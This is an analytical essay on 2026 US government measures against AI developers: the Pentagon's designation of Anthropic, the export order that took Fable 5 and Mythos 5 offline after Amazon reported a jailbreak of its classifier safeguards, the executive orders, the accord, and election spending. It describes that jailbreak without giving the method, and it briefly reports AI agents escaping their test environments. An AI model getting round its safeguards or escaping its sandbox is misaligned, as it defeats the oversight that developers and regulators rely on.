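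Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed most sharply over motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit held that the exclusion followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. The timing of the ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and made it conditional on the contract. But the press had been covering the quarrel for weeks by then, and a dispute over one clause does not explain why housing regulators had to stop using Claude or why Hegseth wanted private companies to shun Anthropic. Lin was also ruling on those broader measures, while the D.C. Circuit was ruling on an exclusion from Pentagon supply chains, for which a contract dispute is a more plausible motive. Hegseth may have excluded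 Anthropic over the clause, and he and Trump may have taken the broader measures to make an example of the company.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question. That argument understates the ruling's significance, because the ruling lets a secretary treat an American company as a security risk without finding that it meant any harm. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the circuit has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not decided whether to rehear the case when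 he wrote on 20 November.

### What each side lost

The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, and Anthropic raised about 400 times that when it listed its shares in November. Losing other customers was the bigger threat. Anthropic told Lin's court that if the designation and the boycott stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars.

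Those figures were a forecast by a company seeking an injunction, and the full set of measures lasted only four weeks. The US District Court for the Northern District of California identified smaller losses. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with the company. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Outside the court record, 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which may have been a larger loss than the Pentagon contract.

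The government argued that Anthropic had suffered little, citing a rise in its valuation and news reports from April and June that its revenue was growing. Lin gave this almost no weight because the growth came after her injunction. She was right about the boycott, since its effect over a full year is unknown. But the section 4713 designation remained in force during those months, and Anthropic still grew. A company with millions of other customers can survive exclusion from military work, but a start-up that sold mainly to the armed forces probably could not, and it would have to weigh a refusal very differently.

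The Pentagon lost time, because it took about seven months to remove Anthropic, in wartime, from software that the military was using to choose targets. Trump's six-month deadline passed on 27 August and the chief information officer's 180-day deadline on 1 September. The department was still working towards a deadline of 30 September when the D.C. Circuit ruled, Mondaq reports. By early October it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven. GenAI.mil had started with Google's Gemini, and the department had since added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

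It is harder to tell how much performance the military gave up, but the administration did not behave as if it could do without Anthropic. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, a scheme to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. It gave government partners access and paid for some of the work itself. Ten days later Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had started using Mythos at around the same time. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so if the reports are right, one branch of the department was adopting an Anthropic model while the others were removing one.

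This suggests that Anthropic's leverage came mainly from Mythos, which it had not yet sold. The Pentagon could replace the Claude models it already had, given some months, because competitors offered similar ones. For a few weeks in spring, officials evidently thought that no other company had a model comparable to Mythos.

### Compulsion, punishment and replacement

The administration never invoked the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the government can use it to force an AI company to give up a usage restriction. Compulsion would have been easiest for the model the Pentagon already had, because it was on machines Anthropic could not reach and the only obstacle was a few contract terms. An order cancelling those terms would have required no work from Anthropic's staff.

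Such an order would have lost its value quickly, because models go out of date. To get the next model, the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic's engineers to train it under orders, for uses their company had publicly called dangerous. Michael might not have wanted a model made that way. He wrote in his memo that the technology is opaque and that a new version could introduce vulnerabilities without the Pentagon's approval. He had this fear while Anthropic was still negotiating with him politely, and he would have had more reason for it if the company were working against its will. A government can compel a company to deliver a model much more easily than it can compel careful work, and it may not notice careless work until the model fails.

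Punishment did not change Anthropic's terms either, but it may have given the government a legal tool for future disputes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the September ruling could let the government use a law aimed at hostile or compromised suppliers against any American company whose restrictions conflict with what the military wants. The lawful version is much weaker than Hegseth's boycott. It covers the Pentagon's own contracts, and contractors must remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq. It is still a serious threat to a company that depends on military sales.

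Congress could forbid the government to designate a domestic company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. By the end of July, next year's defence bill contained language that would do so, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). The surviving designation rests on section 4713, so a change to section 3252 alone would only close a route that Lin has already blocked.

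The Pentagon succeeded in replacing Anthropic, and its legal right to do so was never in doubt. Amodei had offered to help with the move before the ban, so by October, after seven months and two lawsuits, the Pentagon was roughly where it could have been had it accepted his offer. The punishment also served as a warning to other suppliers, but it is not clear that they heeded it. OpenAI published its own limits on military use in July, while both cases were still undecided. Either Anthropic's example did not frighten OpenAI, or the Pentagon objected less to those limits than to Anthropic itself.

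## Can a government stop a release? The export order of June 2026

The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but it could not stop Anthropic from selling it to everyone else. The Commerce Department found a way to do that in June 2026, when it sent Anthropic a letter restricting foreigners' access to the company's two newest models. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer in the world that night, and the order lasted 18 days.

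Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic says it can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so only trusted partners in Project Glasswing could use it. Fable 5 was for the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers checked its conversations and blocked requests for dangerous help with hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would probably still reach nothing dangerous.

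### From a phone call to a shutdown

The government's doubts began before the release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, for access to Mythos. It cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the episode damaged trust. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

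Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, set off the order, perhaps without meaning to. Its researchers were testing Fable 5 when they found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards), and they told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw during a White House call about another subject, and officials referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

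On Friday officials told Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic said they gave the company 90 minutes, and that nobody had previously told it the government considered Fable 5 a national-security threat. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior White House officials told Politico they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. Both accounts could be true if hours of argument ended in a short deadline. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

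### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not forbid Americans to use the models.

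The order applied inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country. If an engineer in San Francisco shows a controlled design to a Canadian colleague, for example, that counts as an export to Canada. Lutnick's letter therefore covered foreign customers living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

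Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Many people also use a model without logging in to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a business may have built the model into its sales or coding software, which sends requests for whichever employee is using it. Anthropic therefore cut off everyone and asked Amazon's cloud service to do the same for "all users in all regions", according to LBC.

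Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown made the order look more drastic than its wording. But Anthropic had only hours to act and risked criminal penalties if foreigners gained access, so a careful lawyer would probably have advised a shutdown anyway.

### The legal authority

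Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send to tell one company privately that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The other was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

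The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order applied to all foreigners, whether British or Chinese. Mayer Brown thinks the government had some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given what the models can reportedly do, but it found no precedent for requiring licences worldwide on that basis.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer sends Fable 5 a question and gets an answer, but never receives the weights. The bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau authority over remote access. As Mayer Brown notes, the letter seemed to be written as if the bureau already had that authority.

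The department's best reply would probably be to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this, so it could hardly deny the danger. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the reply unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled people can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

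Four members of Congress also sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a bipartisan letter of 18 June. They asked whether he had followed the 2018 act, which requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, partly answered at a House hearing in July. He said that there had been no interagency review and that the kind of letter used to issue the order did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

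Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". If Lutnick did go beyond what Congress had authorised, the order was also weak under Justice Jackson's reasoning in Youngstown. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The government withdrew the order a week later.

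### What Anthropic could see and contest

Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a possible narrow jailbreak. The company had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order.

After receiving the Amazon findings, Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, all found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models. But these are a company's tests of its own product, and Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only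 the discovery of minor flaws, not the exploit code.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter that called the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, does that kind of assessment. Officials may have been studying Mythos for months, but they had about a day between Jassy's call to Bessent and Lutnick's letter to evaluate Amazon's discovery.

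Anthropic got no hearing before the order took effect. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but the application would have gone to the department that had just imposed the restriction. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which also review export licences, would at least have seen it too. Anthropic could also have gone to court, as it had over the Pentagon's designations. A judge can undo such an order, but probably not before it has done most of its damage. Anthropic's fastest court victory over the designations, the California injunction in March, came 17 days after it sued, which is almost as long as this whole dispute lasted.

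### Whether Anthropic was reckless

The administration justified the order mainly by citing Anthropic's behavior. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration then acted reluctantly, and he denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

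Officials were angrier in private. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one official says that some of them had thought it was time to give Anthropic a chance and were now questioning that. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic first responded to Amazon's report by saying it was "not a real issue". Officials may also have had a motive that they did not mention to Anthropic. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had got into Mythos.

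Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards beforehand, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had warned at the launch that people would find narrower jailbreaks, as they do in every model. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release anything. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

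Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". MeriTalk reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, took much the same position. Its president, Brad Carson, wanted such decisions insulated from "impulse and political favoritism".

On the public evidence, Anthropic was right about the flaw. The strongest support is that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". We have only Anthropic's account of their view, but the company published it when it badly needed the department's goodwill and would have been foolish to misquote the department's own testers.

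Anthropic's conduct on the Friday is easier to criticise. In April it had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Two months later it told officials that a hole in the safeguards around the same kind of model did not matter. It may have been right, but the officials had no quick way to check. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote that if a company calls its product a munition in every press release, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

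That uncertainty could justify a short stop. If officials wrongly leave a dangerous model on sale, they may not be able to undo the harm, whereas a wrongful stop mostly wastes money and time. But the argument weakens the longer officials have the evidence, and Lutnick's order had no end date. A stop also carries security risks, because some of the customers who lost access were using the models to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

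### The settlement

Amodei spent the first weekend on the phone trying to get the order reversed, while senior technical staff flew to Washington. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline. The version with fewer safeguards came back first because Commerce could vet a hundred organisations but not the public, so for Fable 5 it had to rely on the safeguards.

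Lutnick withdrew the rest of the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which CAISI tested. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also interrupts more of ordinary users' harmless programming work.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The two sides had no agreed way to judge severity on 12 June, when they were arguing over whether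 the flaw was serious.

Lutnick addressed his first letter to Amodei and his last to Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer. Spencer Fane's lawyers took this as a sign that the two sides had negotiated around Amodei, whom the administration had been attacking for months, and they are probably right. A source had told Axios in June that Anthropic and the administration seemed to "speak in different languages", and that an "attitude fix" might help if a technical one proved impossible. In September Brown appeared beside Lutnick at a meeting of G20 ministers. Lutnick had just said in an interview that he trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

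Sending Brown instead of Amodei was sensible for a company whose best products were off the market, but the episode is less reassuring as an example of AI regulation. Brown's manner did not affect how well the classifier worked, yet a company whose co-founders were all as unwelcome in Washington as Amodei might have waited longer for the same decision.

Under the settlement, Lutnick also reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

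### The request to OpenAI

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6, and the White House asked the company to offer it first to a small group of approved customers. Axios reports that OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic's models went offline. On 24 June Altman spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. A source said the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

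OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI gave about 20 companies a preview of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that Altman told his staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". In practice, OpenAI sent officials the names of customers, and the officials gave feedback.

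OpenAI said publicly that it did not want this concession to become the "long-term default", because it kept good tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* justified the concession as the strongest path to a wider release within weeks. OpenAI's tests had put the model below the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. The model had found parts of a possible attack on two web browsers but had not assembled a working one.

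OpenAI's customers were better off than Anthropic's because they did not lose a product they already relied on. But an informal request is even harder to challenge than Lutnick's letter. Legion LegalTech could cite an order and two legal provisions when it sued, but a business that officials left off OpenAI's list had no decision to contest and might never learn that they had considered it. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Dean Ball describing an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power.

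Both companies called for a predictable process, and the administration had a partial rule. An official told Axios in June that other models then on sale were less capable than Mythos and so did not pose the same risk, and that any future model that matched Mythos would have to go through the government first. The treatment of GPT-5.6 fits this rule, which counts against the suspicion that the administration was only retaliating against Anthropic. But officials did not publish a measure of Mythos-level capability or say how good a model's safeguards had to be, so a developer could guess that its model would draw the government's attention but could not tell what would satisfy the examiners.

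### What an export order can reach

Anthropic held to its red lines against the Pentagon for months but settled with the Commerce Department in 18 days. Commerce had taken Anthropic's best products off sale shortly after the company filed to list its shares, a much greater threat than losing the Pentagon contract. Commerce also asked for things Anthropic could accept. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, and his company had been giving federal testers early access for nearly two years. Anthropic might have resisted the order much more if Lutnick had demanded something it considered wrong.

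Export law gives a government less control over what happens inside a company. The order did not forbid Anthropic from improving Mythos or using it internally with American staff. But it barred foreign employees from the model, which could slow research considerably in a laboratory that depends on them. Gary Marcus warned that such orders would persuade Chinese-born researchers to leave American companies and go home, which would help China, the country the controls are mainly meant to restrain.

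At the July hearing Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, given that the president's executive order of 2 June relies on companies to volunteer. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau at Commerce has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that volunteers after hearing this may simply be trying to avoid a similar letter.

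Congress could pass a law that lets officials act as quickly as they did in June, but much less arbitrarily. The law could let them halt a release for a few days on suspicion alone, then require them to show the company their evidence and persuade someone outside the department to extend the halt. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should be examining the bureau's policies rather than paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

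## How much can executives shape government policy?

Three weeks before Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic, President Trump called off a much milder measure because he thought it might slow American companies down. He had just heard from David Sacks and, by some accounts, from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, so it looked as though a few executives could block a White House policy by calling the president.

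An executive has shaped policy only if a leader did something they would not otherwise have done. A call from the executive before a decision does not prove that the call caused it. Executives can shape policy by lobbying, or they may have enough structural power that they don't have to ask.

### The order Trump cancelled and then signed

On 21 May, Trump was due to sign an executive order on reviewing frontier models before their release. The White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

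Reports differ on who persuaded Trump not to sign the AI executive order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) says that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks all spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But Musk said the president spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. There is stronger evidence that Sacks influenced the decision. One official said Sacks had called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Until the night before, officials had believed that Sacks supported the order. Sacks warned that a voluntary review could become compulsory and help China catch up, and Trump told reporters that day that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

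Both the industry and the administration were divided over the order. OpenAI supported it, according to Semafor, while the order's opponents had allies in the National Economic Council and the vice-president's office.

Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. It differs very little from the leaked draft that Gizmodo printed in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

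| | Draft of May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government's early access to a model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| When that period ends | When the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners" | The same |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Compulsory licensing | The order does not authorise it | The same |
| Who decides which models count | The director of the National Security Agency, after a classified benchmark | The same |
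| Commerce Department's part | Agencies consult the head of its standards institute | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through that official |

The draft order was as voluntary as the final one, although WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes the draft's 90 days as a requirement. A company could have offered two weeks, or nothing, under either text. The shorter limit still matters in practice, because officials would probably have treated 90 days as normal and asked companies that offered less to explain why.

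Some in the industry had wanted 14 days but did not get them. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice-President Vance who now works for the lobbying firm BGR, thought Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway" (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

People who wanted stricter rules got even less. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Trump's longtime ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to make testing mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that voluntary review is the most this administration will accept. The think tank CSIS drew a similar conclusion in the title of its *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, which says that "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, "still rule the roost".

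Without Sacks's call, Trump would probably have signed the draft on 21 May. The guests were on their way, and his staff thought they had settled the text. (Gizmodo mentions a rival explanation from Politico, that Trump cancelled because the top chief executives could not come.) Sacks therefore seems to have delayed the signing by 12 days and helped to cut the review period by two-thirds. But Trump already disliked regulation. He had repealed President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and a source told Axios that he "just hates regulation".

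Structural power probably explains more of the order's text than the calls do. Trump relies on a few companies to keep the country ahead of China, so he hesitates to burden them, much as Lindblom would have predicted. But the companies' importance also gave him a reason to sign. Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials enough to start work on the order. WIRED reports that after the cancellation, executives at several of the largest companies told the administration that their models were becoming too powerful for it to put off an order forever. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, revived it. Trump approved it on the night of 1 June, once he felt that enough of the industry would accept 30 days.

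Executives may have gained more from the details, which drew less attention. On 4 August officials presented the leading companies with the review framework that the order had called for. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that only a handful of companies attended and that the administration does not plan to publish the framework. It reportedly covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish. Smaller companies that publish their weights fear that customers will prefer models with the government's approval. A source told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the terms that determine which closed models qualify.

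That arrangement favours large companies over small ones, but the government can still act against the large ones. On the day of the signing, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could "weaponize" their discretion over the review against companies such as Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law, not the new order, to take Anthropic's best models off the market.

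### The slowdown Trump refused

In September Amodei, backed by Altman and Musk, called for companies to improve their models more slowly, which Trump did not want. Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising such concerns and repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to the Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. He continued to promise to keep America in the lead and to expand data centres quickly.

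This is the best evidence that the companies do not outweigh the president. Three of the best-known men in the industry wanted much the same thing, and one of them, Musk, was spending more than $445 million on the year's elections. But because of competition law, the companies needed the government's help to slow down together, so Trump could block a joint slowdown by doing nothing.

Trump's refusal did not prevent companies from slowing down on their own, as Anthropic did in November. It is also unclear how hard Altman and Musk pressed him in private. An executive risks little by endorsing a slowdown that he expects the president to refuse. But if executives could direct Trump's policy, he would at least have softened his language about a danger they said was real.

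In May and September, executives and their allies did well when they asked Trump to hold back from regulation, which he already disliked, and badly when they asked him to support a limit on the industry. Companies can avoid regulation if the president does nothing, but they need him to act if they want rules for the whole industry.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump gave the executives a much weaker measure, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six executives signed it: Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

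Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that each company that signed promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team is to check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator is to assess the safeguards. Both are to report to a committee of independent board members.

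Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Unlike a constitution, which binds people who never signed it, the accord places no duties on Microsoft or Amazon, although the heads of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting. Even the signatories have no legal obligation. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the accord has no penalties or timetable.

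The Force arrived five days later. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles. Stan writes that the Force has no statutory authority and no budget, so it cannot punish a company that ignores the accord.

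Some of its leaders have real power in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency polices deceptive business practices, and he might have a case against a company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned. He is already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Investigating METR is awkward because it evaluates the other two, and companies might now look for an auditor that gives officials less trouble.

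On 3 December the six companies and the administration's task force agreed on dates for the first time, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

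Outsiders can check in the new year whether each company has hired an auditor. They will find it harder to judge whether the auditor is any good, because the company chooses the auditor and a board committee that meets on 31 January may have only a month of the auditor's work to consider. Setting a date for hiring an auditor also leaves open when the audit must be finished and what the company must do if it goes badly.

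The accord adds little to what the most safety-conscious companies had already promised. OpenAI had an independent safety committee on its board, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to outside evaluators before the meeting. The promises may be newer for the other companies. Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning it into law.

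Lobbying only partly explains the missing penalties. Since June, Amodei had been calling for an agency that could keep dangerous models off the market, a much stronger measure than the one he was asked to sign. Trump had also shown in June that he would accept only voluntary measures. He would probably have settled for something like the accord whatever the companies said, although he could hardly have held the ceremony if they had refused to come. Their attendance helped him appear to have a safety policy, and in return he let them keep control of the audits.

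### Election spending

Executives who cannot persuade a president can try to influence who is elected to Congress. Two funding networks fought over AI policy in the November 2026 elections, largely through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

Public First supports stricter oversight, and its nonprofit arm received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Leading the Future, whose backers include Brockman and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wants light federal rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* is the source for the two networks' figures and Musk's total. The other personal figures come from *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler.

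| Who spent | How much | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of its 48 candidates won, on a count made with two races still open |
| Elon Musk | More than $445 million, about half of it for Republicans in Texas | Democrats won nearly every statewide race in Texas |
| Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz | $116 million, mainly to Republicans | Republicans lost control of Congress |
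| Greg and Anna Brockman | $50 million, mainly to Republicans | The same |

These sums overlap because Andreessen and Brockman funded part of Leading the Future. Musk also has business interests outside AI, including rockets and cars. Public First outspent its rival, so the reformers were well funded too. Anthropic is an AI company with a stake in the rules its competitors must follow.

Leading the Future's success rate of about 85 percent is misleading because the network gave to many candidates in safe seats, including some with little record on AI. Most of its candidates in close races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which relies on reporting by WIRED. The worst defeat was in South Carolina, where the Republican senator Darline Graham lost her seat in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Reports put the network's spending for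 her at between $4.1 million and $4.8 million. Her race was the AI super PACs' largest bet of the general election, according to the title of Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

The two networks backed opposite sides in a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million for him, nearly a quarter of its total for the year. Bores lost even though his side had more money, so the spending alone does not explain the result. Fortune (2026) found at the time that AI companies had got very little for their money across 35 elections.

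Leading the Future may have had aims beyond winning seats. Sacha Haworth, who runs a campaign group called the Tech Oversight Project, accused it of trying to frighten lawmakers away from AI regulation altogether. If that worked, the main effect would be that lawmakers never introduced some bills, which election results would not show. Some evidence points the other way. Two others who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in the House of Representatives with Public First's support, and Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign.

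One of Public First's super PACs spent more than $1.6 million helping Valerie Foushee win her Democratic primary in March, shortly after she condemned the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic. She may well have held that view anyway, as many Democrats did. But voters have reason to ask whether the money influenced her, just as they would if a member of Congress who opposed regulation had received money from Andreessen.

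Republicans would probably have lost much of this ground whatever the industry spent, because voters nationally had turned against them. AI also seems to have hurt the politicians who supported it. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats in important races. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

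In Texas and Ohio, two of the main sites for new data centres, Democrats beat sitting Republicans partly by campaigning on unease about the centres. These results are a problem for the donors and for Lindblom's theory that politicians protect investment, because elected officials who see them may worry less about driving investment away and more about being seen to welcome it.

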